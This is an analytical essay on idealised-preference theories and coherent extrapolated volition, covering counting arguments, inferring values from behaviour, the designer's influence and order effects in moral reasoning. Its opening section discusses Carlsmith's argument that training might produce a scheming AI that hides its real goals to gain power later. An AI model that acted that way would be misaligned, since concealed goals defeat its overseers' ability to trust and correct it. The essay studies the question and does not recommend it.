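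To say that "most" possible values are bad, we also need a measure, which is a rule for how much weight to give each part of the range of possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a forum post, uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the difficulty of choosing one. In the paradox, you draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the edge, and then draw a straight line across the circle at random. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if you choose the line's two endpoints at random on the edge, 1/2 if you choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. Each method gives equal weight to all its options, so "at random" has no definite meaning until you specify how to choose the line.

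Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object to counting arguments in general. They criticise Joe Carlsmith's argument about scheming, which is when an AI hides its real goals to gain power later. The argument is that a schemer could have almost any goal, while an honest AI needs a fairly specific one, so there are "more" possible schemers and training should be expected to produce one.

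Belrose and Pope reply that the same kind of argument can lead to a false conclusion. Researchers trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to add four-digit numbers using 992 of the 100 million possible sums. Of the rules that get all 992 right, vastly more get most other sums wrong than get most of them right. If counting rules were a good way to predict what a network learns, this one should have failed on new sums, but networks trained on this problem do learn to generalise.

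They also cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately produced networks that were nearly perfect on their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. The bad networks often closely resembled good ones internally, yet ordinary training reliably found the good ones. The spiked proxies that Cross and colleagues construct could likewise be very close to human values and still almost impossible to reach by any normal process.

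Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule of treating all possibilities as equally likely when you have no reason to favour any of them. They think it is invalid because you could describe any event as "either it happens or it doesn't" and give it a probability of 50%.

Some commenters defended a modified counting argument that gives simpler goals more weight. This explains the success at addition, because more of a network's possible internal settings correspond to simple rules than to complicated ones. One commenter argued that some way of weighting goals is always necessary, and that under every reasonable one most goals still differ from human values. Another asked what the counting then added to the argument. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost all possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but a guess near 0.6 is very likely to be close. Cross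 and colleagues add that a goal's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, so one can make any particular goal as probable or improbable as one likes by choosing the language. Belrose replied to critics that it was fair to say "no evidence" when the amount was negligible.

In the discussion under the 2026 post, one commenter argued that friendly goals will get a tiny share under almost any measure, unless someone builds very specific information into the measure. The post's author replied that probably very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution made legs common. The commenter seems right about a mind picked blindly from all possible minds, but the author also seems right that very few real processes pick blindly.

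Idealisation starts with a human being, who provides the kind of specific information that the commenter said a measure would need. The abundance of paperclip-loving minds among all possible minds is therefore weak evidence about what an idealised person would want. To defend the third step, a critic would have to estimate how likely each result is among those that the permitted changes could produce from a human starting point. None of these writers provides such an estimate.

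How far a person's values move depends on how each change relates to the ones before it. If her values can vary in hundreds of ways and each change is random, she will almost certainly keep moving further from where she began, because few of the possible changes would take her back. But if her standards correct earlier mistakes, or the process tends to settle near her present values, she could make a thousand changes and remain close to them.

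Successful machine learning gives limited reassurance, because training checks a network against known answers. A network learning addition, for example, trains on sums with known answers, and researchers can test it on more of them. Idealised preferences have no list of correct answers to check against, so someone has to decide in advance which changes count as improvements. That decision affects which results the procedure is likely to reach.

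## How much of the result comes from the designer rather than the person?

An idealised-preference procedure needs a designer to work out what a person values now and then decide which changes to her count as improvements. The designer can add aims while doing either job, perhaps without noticing. This is a problem for the argument from material, according to which every aim in the result comes from the person.

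### Reading values from behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that watching what someone does isn't enough to learn what she values, even for an observer who can predict what she would do in every situation.

In their model, a person has a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those scores into behaviour. The planner contains all her reasoning and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

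Suppose Ruth drinks coffee every morning and tea every evening. At least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | Score for the drink she takes | Score for the other drink | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational Ruth | 1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the higher score |
| Perverse Ruth | −1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the lower score |
| Rule-following Ruth | 0 | 0 | Coffee in the morning and tea in the evening, whatever the scores |

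Watching Ruth for longer won't reveal which of the three versions she is, because all three always do the same thing. But an AI built to serve her would bring coffee to rational Ruth in the morning and tea to perverse Ruth, and rule-following Ruth wouldn't care what it brought.

Idealisation makes this worse. If the procedure removes Ruth's reasoning errors, rational Ruth keeps choosing the same drinks, because she wasn't making any errors. Perverse Ruth has chosen the wrong drink every time, so she changes every choice. Rule-following Ruth has made no errors either, since nothing matters to her, so any goal she ends up with must have come from somewhere else.

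Any reward function can fit any behaviour, because some possible planner ignores the function's scores and produces that behaviour anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the AI does, some reward function fits everything Ruth does and makes the AI's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

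The usual scientific preference for simpler theories gives little reason to reject perverse Ruth, even though that explanation looks contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Suppose the shortest program that predicts everything Ruth does is a million lines long. Describing rule-following Ruth takes only a few more lines, which set all the scores to zero. Describing rational Ruth takes a few extra lines that give a 1 to whatever the program predicts and a 0 to everything else, and perverse Ruth takes a couple of minus signs on top of that. No correct explanation can be much shorter than these, because adding a few lines to it would produce a program that predicts Ruth.

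The true explanation is probably longer. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of Ruth would have to include the strength of every bias she has, and we can't work out those numbers from her behaviour alone. A preference for simplicity may therefore favour a false explanation. It also can't separate the true explanation from its opposite. If we reverse all of Ruth's real scores, and reverse her planner so that it treats high scores as low ones, the new explanation is about as short as the old one and fits her behaviour just as well.

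These results hold for any programming language in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a score, are short. The claim that the true explanation is longer is only a conjecture, though a plausible one. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that a specially chosen language could reverse the ranking, as with any measure of simplicity, but you would already have to know the true explanation to design one.

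### Assumptions that break the tie

People understand one another well enough to choose presents, so they must have some way of ruling out perverse Ruth. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. Nobody could learn these from observation alone.

A common assumption of this kind is noisy rationality, which says that people make mistakes but choose better options more often. This rules out perverse Ruth. In the usual version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^v, where v is its value to the person. If Ruth chose coffee on nine mornings out of ten, coffee would be worth about 2.2 units more to her than tea, because e^2.2 is about 9.

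Assuming noisy rationality gives odd results when people make the same mistake repeatedly. A man resolves every morning to give up smoking and smokes on nine evenings out of ten. A designer who assumes noisy rationality would conclude that he strongly prefers smoking. If the designer assumes instead that people give too much weight to the next hour, the same behaviour may show that he values his health more. Researchers have built models that infer a person's preferences and this kind of short-sightedness together, but they had to decide beforehand which biases to look for.

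Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a newer approach, from a paper then under review, in which an AI learns the planner for itself. The approach assumes either that the planner is close to noisily rational or that the AI can first learn how people plan from examples with known goals. They call this a promising first try. The designer has to specify much less than with a list of biases, but still has to make one of these assumptions.

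Other researchers question whether there is a single set of preferences to find. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives several reasons to stop treating preferences as basic, including the difficulty of inferring them from behaviour. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that preferences come in layers, some more lasting or abstract than others, and that it is unclear which should have authority. The smoker has at least two layers, and it would be natural to side with his wish to quit. But if a man resolves every morning to work harder and spends every evening with his children, many of us would side with his choice to be with his children.

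Designers will probably disagree about such cases, because people disagree about what is rational. In one study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of the questions can affect what people report about their values. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an account of someone's values also carries information about whoever produced it, including their culture and personality.

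No sensible designer would choose perverse Ruth, so the theorem alone shouldn't alarm anyone. More ordinary cases are the ones to worry about. Suppose a man gives generously to his neighbours and nothing to strangers abroad. One designer thinks he values his neighbours more. Another thinks he values everyone equally but fails to imagine distant suffering. Both explanations fit his giving, and neither is absurd. After idealisation, the first designer's version of him still favours his neighbours, while the second's sends his money overseas. A designer with strong views about charity could easily choose between these explanations on moral grounds while believing the choice was based on psychology.

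CEV could examine people's minds as well as their behaviour, as Yudkowsky does when he looks inside Fred's mind and finds hatred. This would help a good deal, because if we could see Ruth's brain weighing up coffee and tea, she probably isn't just following a rule. But nothing in the brain is labelled as a value, and the same processes produce her considered opinions and her bad habits, so someone still has to decide which is which.

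The designer must also decide which of the improved person's mental states to consult. People generally assume it should be her wants and not the dreams she has at night. This is surely right, but the reason can't just be that her wants are in her head, because her dreams are too.

### A wiser vacuum cleaner

A robot vacuum cleaner is a simpler case, because we can read its goal in its code. It has a map of the house, a program for planning routes, and an instruction to keep every floor on the map clean. If we tried to make it wiser by giving it a map of the whole Earth and a faster route planner, it would try to vacuum the Earth. It would be much more effective, but it would have no better idea of whether the floors were worth cleaning. We might also expect a wise robot to notice the people in the house and care about waking them, but we would have to add that ourselves, because nothing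 in the code leads there.

For the robot, extrapolation is easy and unnecessary, since its goal is already written down. But learning can change a person's goals as well as their methods. Suppose a man has spent his life following the conventions of his home town. Most of us would hope that a wiser version of him would ask what the conventions were for, and perhaps break a few. A designer who treated him like the robot would instead produce a man who conformed perfectly. To get the wiser version, the designer has to find something in him that could lead him to question convention, or add it.

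There is also no standard way to scale a person up. The robot's map and route planner are separate parts, but a person's beliefs, feelings and habits are mixed together. A designer might double a woman's memory and speed of thought, with or without doubling her sensitivity to other people's pain. The two versions of her could want quite different things, and it is hard to see why either would be the correct one. Or suppose some of her moral opinions contradict each other, and this bothers her slightly. If scaling her up makes it bother her more, she may give up an opinion she cherished. If it doesn't, she may live with the contradiction, as people live with inconsistent tastes in food.

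The problem is less serious for small changes. Biologists can often say which of two similar animals is fitter without knowing what a perfectly fit animal would be. Similarly, a night's sleep and another week to think would improve most people's judgement by almost anyone's standards. It is much less clear what you would want if you had a brain the size of a galaxy, because designers could build that brain in many ways and can't check their work against what you already want.

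### Circular ideals and neutral ideals

A designer who describes the ideal person in value terms, as wise, compassionate and free from prejudice, has already answered some of the questions that the procedure was supposed to settle. If every extrapolated person has to be compassionate, we should expect them all to favour compassion. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, notes that a theory on which ideal judges make things right can't define ideal conditions as those in which people reach the right answers, "on pain of circularity".

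The designer can instead describe the ideal in neutral terms, such as knowing every fact or reflecting for a thousand years. But then it is unclear why the result should have any authority over the person, since brainwashing can also be described in neutral terms.

Suppose a year of silence in a certain monastery convinces nearly every visitor that family ties are unimportant, though the monks say nothing false and force nobody to stay. Someone designing an idealisation of a devoted mother must decide whether to include that year. If it is included, her idealised self will no longer put her children first, and will be grateful to the monks. If it is left out, the designer needs a reason, and the obvious one, that her love for her children is worth keeping, is a value judgement.

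We could reject any influence that could have convinced her of anything, as the hypnotic spirals could, but this test would wrongly exclude an ordinary childhood, because a child usually comes to love whatever family and town she grows up in. It might also wrongly allow the monastery, which may work only because of what the monks believe.

Giving someone full information seems the most neutral way to improve their preferences, and it is all the man with the glass of petrol needs, but it helps less when someone's values conflict. Suppose a woman thinks that she must keep her promises and must not hurt her brother, and she has promised to do something that will hurt him. She could know every fact about the case, including how hurt he will be, and still not know which duty matters more. If her idealised self has an answer, something besides the facts must have produced it, perhaps her character,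 the order in which she learned things, or a rule that the designer chose.

### Who judges the judge?

We might hope to justify the choice of an ideal by checking it against a further standard. Ben-Moshe examines this problem of justification for a theory based on Adam Smith's impartial spectator, an imagined onlooker who is well informed, has no personal stake, and can feel what other people feel. The theory holds that conduct is right if the spectator would approve of it, so it needs to explain why we should trust the spectator.

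Smith thought that we approve of someone's feelings when we find that we share them, so if we ask whether the spectator approves of their own reactions, the answer will always be yes. If we bring in a second spectator to judge the first, we need to explain why the second doesn't decide what is right instead, and who judges the second. The philosopher Geoffrey Sayre-McCord suggested asking instead whether the spectator would approve of our relying on them. Ben-Moshe replies that the spectator would need some standard for answering that question too.

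Ben-Moshe's solution is to let the actual person be the judge. The test is whether she could recognise the spectator as the best version of her own moral self. He gives three reasons for stopping there:

- The test only has to reassure us that the spectator is a suitable judge, and doesn't itself make any conduct right.
- If someone wholeheartedly identifies with an ideal, that commitment carries through to every higher level at which we might question it.
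- Any higher standard would probably mean nothing to beings like us.

The last reason seems the strongest, but it works only if the idealisation is modest. Ben-Moshe accepts this, and thinks Firth's ideal observer, who knows and perceives everything, would fail the test because no human being could identify with it. So the regress can stop at the actual person only if the procedure stops while she can still recognise herself.

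Ben-Moshe also admits that his theory builds in a commitment to impartiality. He considers this modest, since even a slaveholder thinks that a judge should be impartial between slaveholders. He expects better information and repeated acts of sympathy to widen the circle, and his example is John Newton, an English slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist. (Newton had also converted to Christianity, which may explain part of the change.)

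A designer who wants to idealise a slaveholder's preferences has to decide whose lives the slaveholder should imagine living. Vividly imagining the lives of the people he owns could well change his mind about slavery, while imagining the lives of other slaveholders may never do so. Nearly everyone today would choose the first procedure, and rightly, but the slaveholder himself might not have chosen it. In that case, much of the moral result would come from the designer's choice rather than from the slaveholder.

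### An adult, an infant and a dog

The fewer values and opinions a person starts with, the more the designer has to supply. An adult has commitments to particular people, opinions about fairness, and some idea of which arguments and advisers to trust. These often conflict, and the designer can get many of them wrong, but they provide plenty to work with.

A newborn baby has hunger, fear, an interest in faces, and an enormous capacity to learn. Extrapolating her preferences means choosing an upbringing for her. A designer could raise her in a monastery or in a merchant's family, and either would develop abilities she really has, but she has no preference between them. The result will very likely be human, because almost any upbringing by humans produces a human adult. But the human range is wide enough to include the crowd at the execution by torture, and the designer largely decides where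 in that range she ends up.

A dog can't follow an argument, so the designer would have to give it language and most of the ability to reason. Its loyalty might then grow into friendship with all humanity or into blind obedience to one man. When vets decide whether to operate on a dog, they consider its pain and how much longer it could enjoy its life. They don't ask what the dog would say if it had a philosopher's brain, and it isn't obvious that the answer would reflect the dog's own preferences.

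*Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, a forum post from April 2026, predicts that most animals and most AI systems would end up far from human values if they were extrapolated. Its author would rather extrapolate a dictator than a random non-human mammal, because even dictators have friends, people they love, and a sense of beauty they share with most humans. This is a guess, and the author admits having no confident model of when extrapolation goes well. The prediction seems reasonable for a dog that develops by its own standards. But a human designer who kept adding human faculties and standards could probably turn a dog into something that wrote poetry and worried about justice. So a humanlike result doesn't show that the starting point produced it.

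To separate the designer's contribution from the person's, we could imagine two designers who each extrapolate both Ruth and a dog. If one designer turns both of them into opera lovers and the other turns both into mountaineers, those interests came from the designers. If Ruth still cares about her sister under both designers, and the dog doesn't care about Ruth's sister under either, that concern came from Ruth.

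An adult can also be a poor starting point if the designer knows too little about her. An AI that has only Ruth's shopping receipts will have to invent most of its model of her, however rich her actual values are. Extrapolation starts from everything in a human mind only if the model of that mind contains everything relevant, and the designer knows what is relevant.

### Letting people choose their own extrapolation

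A defender of CEV can answer that adults, unlike babies and dogs, have views about how their own preferences should be extrapolated. Most people trust their judgement more when they are sober and rested. They want advice from honest friends, and they don't want to be hypnotised. Yudkowsky's phrase "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" means that these views control the procedure. Each person then supplies their own ideal, so the designer doesn't impose one.

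This limits the designer considerably. It rules out brain injuries and spinning spirals for nearly everyone, and would probably rule out the monastery for a mother who knew what happened there. It is also the best available reply to the circularity problem, because if the ideal comes from the person's own values, then the presence of values in it is not an objection.

But the designer still has to discover what those views are, which brings back the problem of reading someone's values. On Monday the smoker may wish to be free of cravings, and on Friday he may wish to worry less about his health. Asking him may not settle which he prefers. *Constructive Alignment* argues that people partly construct their preferences while interacting with AI systems, so his answer may depend partly on how the AI asked.

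Someone's views about extrapolation may also look like mistakes. A member of a strict sect might want his idealised self never to read a book by an outsider. If the designer respects this, the procedure may preserve beliefs that he would have given up after a week of reading in a library. If the designer gives him the books anyway, the ideal is no longer his own. It doesn't help to say that he would want the books if he were better informed, because the dispute is about whether to inform him better.

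Another drawback of consulting his idealised views is that nearly any procedure will pass if the test is whether he approves of it afterwards. A process that made him love paperclips would probably also leave him delighted that he had gone through it.

It also isn't obvious that a person's views about extrapolation should outrank their other values. Fred wants to kill Steve but also wants to be free of hatred, and CEV gives priority to the second wish, which seems right. But suppose a woman wants to become perfectly consistent, and consistency would require her to stop loving a brother who has treated her badly. Only her wish for consistency is a view about how she should change. She might still reasonably judge a procedure bad if it takes away that love, whatever she said about consistency beforehand.

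The reply works best where the details of the procedure don't change the result. Probably every procedure that Ruth would accept leaves her opposed to torturing strangers for fun. If so, the designer can choose any of them, and that part of the result comes from Ruth. Where the procedures she would accept give different results, the designer could show her those results and let her choose. Her choice would deserve respect, but she would be making up her mind at that moment, and the AI could not have calculated her answer from what she already wanted.

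## Does the order of learning and reflection change the result?

Even if everyone agrees on what a person should learn, someone has to decide what she learns first. Suppose Hannah has no firm view about assisted dying. In one run of an idealisation, she first works on a hospital ward where several patients beg to die, and concludes that a life can become too painful to be worth living. Years later she befriends a man who is almost completely paralysed and glad to be alive, and thinks of him as a lucky exception. In another run, she meets the man first and concludes that healthy people badly underestimate lives like his. When she later works on the ward, she blames the patients' despair on poor pain relief. Both Hannahs have met the same people and know the same facts, but one supports assisted dying and the other opposes it.

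A procedure is path-dependent if making the same improvements in a different order or manner changes its result. Path dependence gives designers another way to influence the result, even if they add no aims and tell no lies. One commenter on Armstrong's *Mahatma Armstrong* (2013), a short story about an idealisation that goes wrong, objects that no human brain can hold everything there is to know. An AI would therefore have to choose what to tell a person and in what order. The commenter suspects that hearing a hundred heartwarming stories, for example, might change how much someone cares.

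### Mood, sequence and many ideal selves

A commenter called Marcello raised this problem with Yudkowsky in 2008, during a series of posts about morality. He saw no particular reason to expect an extrapolation to be coherent, because small accidents, such as someone's mood when she hears an argument, could affect which arguments she comes to trust. The effect could easily outlast the mood. If she accepts a case for strict impartiality while cheerful, she may use it to judge the next argument and reject one that would have persuaded her the day before.

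Yudkowsky replied by repeating the rule from CEV that an AI should act only where wishes cohere. Another defender imagined a thousand copies of one thoughtful man, living together comfortably and debating what to do with the universe until a large majority agreed on a plan. He expected slightly different versions of the debate to produce different plans, but would have been happy to pick one at random. Both defenders accepted that order may matter and tried to limit the harm. Their replies work only if the different runs have enough in common, which Marcello doubted.

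Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, treats this as a problem for idealising subjectivism, the view that something is valuable for you because an idealised version of you would value it. People acquire many of their values by accident. In his example, you meet Suzy, a young doctor keen on the Stoics and cryptocurrency, follow her to Delaware for her residency, start reading Seneca and make libertarian friends. If accidents like this also affect idealisation, there may be many versions of you who know everything and have reasoned equally well but value different things. Nothing makes one of them a better guide than the others, so there may be no single answer to what is valuable for you.

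As with the smoker, asking the person as he is now what kind of reflection he trusts may not settle the matter. Carlsmith points out that his answer may also depend on the weather, his breakfast, or which books he has read. If you then ask which of his answers represents him best, that answer may vary from day to day too.

### Can one person compare every life?

Philosophers had found related problems in full-information theories, such as Brandt's and Railton's, well before 2004.

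Brandt's test relies on vivid exposure to the facts, but Velleman objects that the same facts can be represented in different ways, which may have different effects on what a person wants. A smoker who has read a table of death rates may learn nothing new about his own chances from a film of a man dying of lung cancer, but the film could end a craving that the table did not. Asking for the most vivid version doesn't help much, because another film could show the pleasure of smoking with friends just as vividly.

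A defender of Brandt could show the smoker every version and count only the desires that survive them all. This test seems reasonable, but many desires will survive only some versions, and the test will leave those undecided.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the full-information approach unworkable because of what a person would have to do to compare all the lives open to her. To compare life as a nun with life as a trader, she may need more than written descriptions, since part of what she needs to know is how each life feels from the inside. If she lives as a trader first, she will bring her memories of trading into the convent and never find out what convent life is like for someone who has known nothing else. She could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but it is hard to see why we should trust the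 judgement of someone who has just remembered several lifetimes at once.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rank every possible life, but a more modest procedure can avoid much of it. The man with the glass of petrol doesn't need to compare whole lives, and a woman choosing between two jobs can learn a good deal from a month in each. She may still be unable to rank some pairs of lives, and the procedure could leave those pairs unranked and let her choose.

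Connie Rosati asked in 1995 whether the fully informed person would still be the person whose good is at issue. What someone can appreciate depends partly on her character. A shy woman may be unable to appreciate a politician's life without acquiring some of the politician's love of crowds. After hundreds of such changes, the informed woman may have little in common with the shy one, and it becomes unclear why the informed woman's preferences should settle what is good for the shy one. This threatens much of the appeal of full-information theories because, as Loeb explains in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995), it is attractive to think that a person's good depends on something in her.

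Railton's theory has a partial answer, because the informed person advises someone in the actual person's position instead of choosing for herself. A good doctor can likewise advise patients who are very unlike her. But the doctor relies on knowing what her patients want, while the informed person's advice will also depend on what she has come to care about.

Carlsmith doubts that it matters whether the idealised self is literally the same person as the actual self. Some kind of psychological continuity might be enough. This seems right, since we wouldn't usually ignore advice from our older selves just because they had changed. But continuity doesn't remove path dependence, because the shy woman could develop in many directions without any break in continuity, depending on which lives she tries first.

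### Why order shouldn't matter to a perfect reasoner

Probability theory gives a partial reply to all this. A Bayesian reasoner holds each belief with some probability and updates it by asking how probable the belief is given everything she has learned. For a hypothesis H and two pieces of evidence A and B,

P(H | A and B) = P(H and A and B) / P(A and B).

If she learns B before A, the formula contains "B and A" instead of "A and B". These are the same event, so she ends up with the same probability.

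Suppose Hannah thinks there is a 50% chance that fish feel pain. She then reads one study whose findings are four times as likely if fish feel pain as if they don't, and another whose findings are half as likely. Neither study affects how much the other should count. If she reads them in that order, her probability rises to 80% and then falls to 67%. In the opposite order, it falls to 33% and then rises to 67%.

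The two orders lead to the same result only once she has read both studies. If she loses interest in fish at 33% and stops reading, the order has made a lasting difference. A procedure that stops early, or that lets people choose what to read next, can therefore be path-dependent even for a perfect reasoner.

The Bayesian reply also gives reason to think that at least one Hannah has made a mistake about assisted dying. If she treats the paralysed man as an exception only because she met him second, she is letting the order affect how much his case counts. She should ask what she would have thought of the ward if she had met him first. To the extent that the two Hannahs disagree about how often people in terrible health want to live, better reasoning should bring them to agree. This supports the range claim, because nearly every procedure permits better reasoning.

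But the proof is about beliefs, and people also acquire tastes. A student finds his first beer disgusting, keeps drinking it because his friends do, and loves it within a year. If his friends drink tea instead, he never takes up beer or misses it. Neither version of him needs to have any false beliefs. Both are content, and their tastes are reflectively stable, meaning that neither wants, on reflection, to change his own.

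The student could learn to love hundreds of things but doesn't have time for them all, so the fact that he would enjoy each one doesn't tell him which tastes to acquire. The tea drinker may still be missing something. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) gives the example of someone who would love pineapple if he tried it, and it is natural to think that pineapple would be good for him even if he has no desire for it now.

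Some preferences are even less stable. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist considers a man who knows he will prefer being single if he marries and being married if he stays single. He can foresee both lives perfectly and still have no settled preference to guide him.

Some tastes probably work like disguised predictions, so a defender might try to apply the Bayesian proof to tastes in general. Food poisoning, for example, can put someone off a favourite dish, as if his body had learned that the dish was bad for him. If all tastes worked like this, enough experience would correct the misleading ones, and the order of learning would matter less. But beer and tea both give the student roughly what he expects, so more experience of either won't make his two versions agree.

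Hannah's opinion is probably part belief and part something more like taste. She has beliefs about pain and recovery, but she also weighs relieving suffering against preserving life. As with the woman whose promise would hurt her brother, the facts may not settle which matters more, so the two Hannahs could agree on every fact and still disagree about assisted dying.

### Experiments on order

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) tested whether the order of cases affects professional philosophers' moral judgements. In one kind of case, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone can divert it onto a side-track, where it will kill one person. In Push, someone can save the five only by pushing a man into its path. Most people who see Switch first accept diverting the boxcar but still condemn pushing the man. People who see Push first condemn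 it, and are then more likely to condemn Switch too.

Philosophers showed order effects about as large as those in two comparison groups. The order of the cases also seemed to affect their principles. The researchers then asked about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect. According to Schwitzgebel's *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if they had seen Switch first, and 46% if they had seen Push first. When the researchers also varied the order of two cases about moral luck, endorsement ranged from 28% to 70%, and from 29% to 62% among those with a PhD and a background in ethics. All of these philosophers had seen every case before answering, so the groups differed only in the order.

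In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), the same researchers, Schwitzgebel and Cushman, tried to eliminate the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each saw Switch and either Push or Drop. In Drop, someone pulls a lever to drop a person into the boxcar's path. The researchers told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. This roughly doubled the time they took.

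| Result | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Gave Push and Switch the same rating (everyone, 2015) | 24% | 45% |
| Gave Drop and Switch the same rating (everyone, 2015) | 46% | 70% |
| Gave both cases the same rating (professors specialising in ethics, 2015) | 26% | 56% |
| Endorsed double effect (philosophers, 2012) | 62% | 46% |
| Endorsed double effect (philosophers, 2015) | 59% | 62% |

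Neither reflection nor expertise detectably reduced the order effects. The effects were not clearly different for philosophers who already knew such cases, or for those who said they had held a stable opinion about them before the experiment. The effect looked larger among ethics specialists, but that comparison included only 99 of them and the difference could be due to chance.

The same experiment gives some support to Velleman's point about representation. In one problem, a disease threatens 800 people. One programme will save 200 of them, and a riskier one has a 25% chance of saving everyone and a 75% chance of saving nobody. Some participants instead read how many people would die under each programme. In problems of this kind, 79% of philosophers chose the risky option when they read about deaths, and only 32% did when they read about people saved. One possible explanation is that people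 read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200". Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this, because the wording made less difference when people had just seen a similar problem worded the other way.

The 2015 study did not reproduce the effect of order on the doctrine of double effect. That result about principles had been the best evidence that an accident of order could shape a person's later thinking. The judgements about particular cases may only show that people waver. If a philosopher says one thing on Monday and another on Tuesday, an idealisation could involve asking her many times, in many orders, and recording how often she gives each answer. Path dependence is a bigger problem if Monday's answer changes how she reasons for the rest of her life, and we can't learn much about that from a questionnaire that takes a few minutes.

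## Can a series of acceptable steps end outside human values?

The order in which a person happens to make judgements does the most damage when one judgement changes how they make the next. In *Mahatma Armstrong*, Armstrong imagines this happening to him with every judgement. He begins with a wish that most people would admire and ends by trying to destroy all life, although nobody forces or tricks him. Each numbered item below describes a new version of him.

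1. Armstrong 1 wants to be more altruistic and to care more about other people.
2. Armstrong 2 wants to go further. He makes himself perfectly impartial between humans and starts to care more about animals.
3. Armstrong 3 can't see why humans should matter more than animals, so he extends equal concern to every creature that can feel.
4. Armstrong 4 worries that the ability to feel has no clear boundary, and extends his concern to all living things.
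5. Armstrong 5 notices that life has no clear boundary either, since viruses are hard to classify. He decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty.
6. Armstrong 6 reflects that the right beholder could find beauty in anything, so he makes himself value everything.
7. Armstrong 7 sees animals eating each other and damaging valuable rocks. He decides to try to destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in a world where nothing changes.

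Armstrong claims only that this could happen, not that it would. Other paths might leave him caring about nothing except preventing suffering, or about nothing at all. He denies that Armstrong 7's values deserve any credit for having developed from his own. He writes that torture could probably make him accept any values, and that nobody thinks this would give those values authority over him. An imagined opponent objects that Armstrong would have followed this path willingly. Armstrong replies that, now he knows where it leads, he must change the path he wants to follow. He isn't sure whether that means giving up on altruism, on changing his own motives, or on learning more, all of which sound good to him.

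### Gandhi and the murder pills

Scott Alexander describes a thought experiment about Gandhi in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012). Gandhi would refuse to take a pill that turned him into an unstoppable murderer, even for a million dollars. But he would accept a million dollars to take a pill that made him 1% less reluctant to kill, because he would still be very unlikely to hurt anybody and could save lives by giving the money to charity.

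Gandhi might sensibly plan to take five pills and keep 95% of his original reluctance to kill. But 95%-Gandhi then decides whether to take the sixth pill, and he minds violence a little less and thinks 90% would be fine. If each Gandhi is willing to give up five points of reluctance but no more, twenty such decisions leave him with none.

Gandhi is bribed to take the pills and never thinks they make him a better person. A procedure that allowed only improvements would rule out the first pill, so his story doesn't count directly against CEV. Each Armstrong, by contrast, believes he is improving. In both stories, every change also alters the standard for judging the next change, which the argument from endorsement doesn't account for. Alexander expects slippery slopes of this kind wherever changing the rules also changes people's opinions about how the rules should change.

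### Which step was the mistake?

Yudkowsky replied to Armstrong with a short scene in which a programmer shows the story to a young AI as an example of what CEV should not do. The AI accepts the example, then asks which transition is the first forbidden one and what general rule forbids it. In another commenter's continuation, the programmer admits he isn't smart enough to answer and asks the AI to make him a little smarter. The AI responds by asking him for the general rule about which upgrades are safe.

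Commenters who tried to answer the AI's question chose different steps. One picked the first, because "more altruism" is too vague to preserve anyone's values. A person can become more altruistic by doing more for those she already helps, by helping more people, or by deciding that more kinds of thing can receive help, and Armstrong 1 never says which he means. Another commenter objected to treating an unclear boundary as no boundary. Nobody can say exactly when day becomes night, but noon is still brighter than midnight, and Armstrong 4 could likewise have given less weight to creatures that feel less. A third thought that concern for others needs some basis, and that if the basis is pleasure and pain, viruses and rocks never qualify. A fourth would have forbidden only the last step, because the earlier ones at least had reasons.

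These are good criticisms of the story. Armstrong told one critic to substitute a different drift if this one didn't convince him. However, the critics agreed that the ending was terrible but not on where the error was, and a designer would have to find the error before running the procedure.

One could leave it to the improved person to catch bad steps, because CEV is supposed to make people think better as well as care more. Armstrong 5 decides to value all worthwhile things, which is circular because it just means valuing whatever is valuable. A commenter doubted that Armstrong 1 would make this mistake, and thought a wiser Armstrong 5 should be even more likely to catch it. This seems right about mistakes in reasoning, but better thinking helps less when a step changes what someone cares about. Gandhi can still reason perfectly well with half his old reluctance to kill.

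A more radical reply is that Armstrong 7 may look absurd to us only because we are ignorant. The commenter Lukas Gloor compared Armstrong to an eighteenth-century white man who rejects rights for black people because he thinks women would be next. Gloor thought Armstrong 1 should have no say on the conclusion until he has gone through all the arguments, because his present values may imply things he would find even more absurd. Gloor was still sure that this series had gone wrong, but he judged that from the reasoning at each step, not from the ending.

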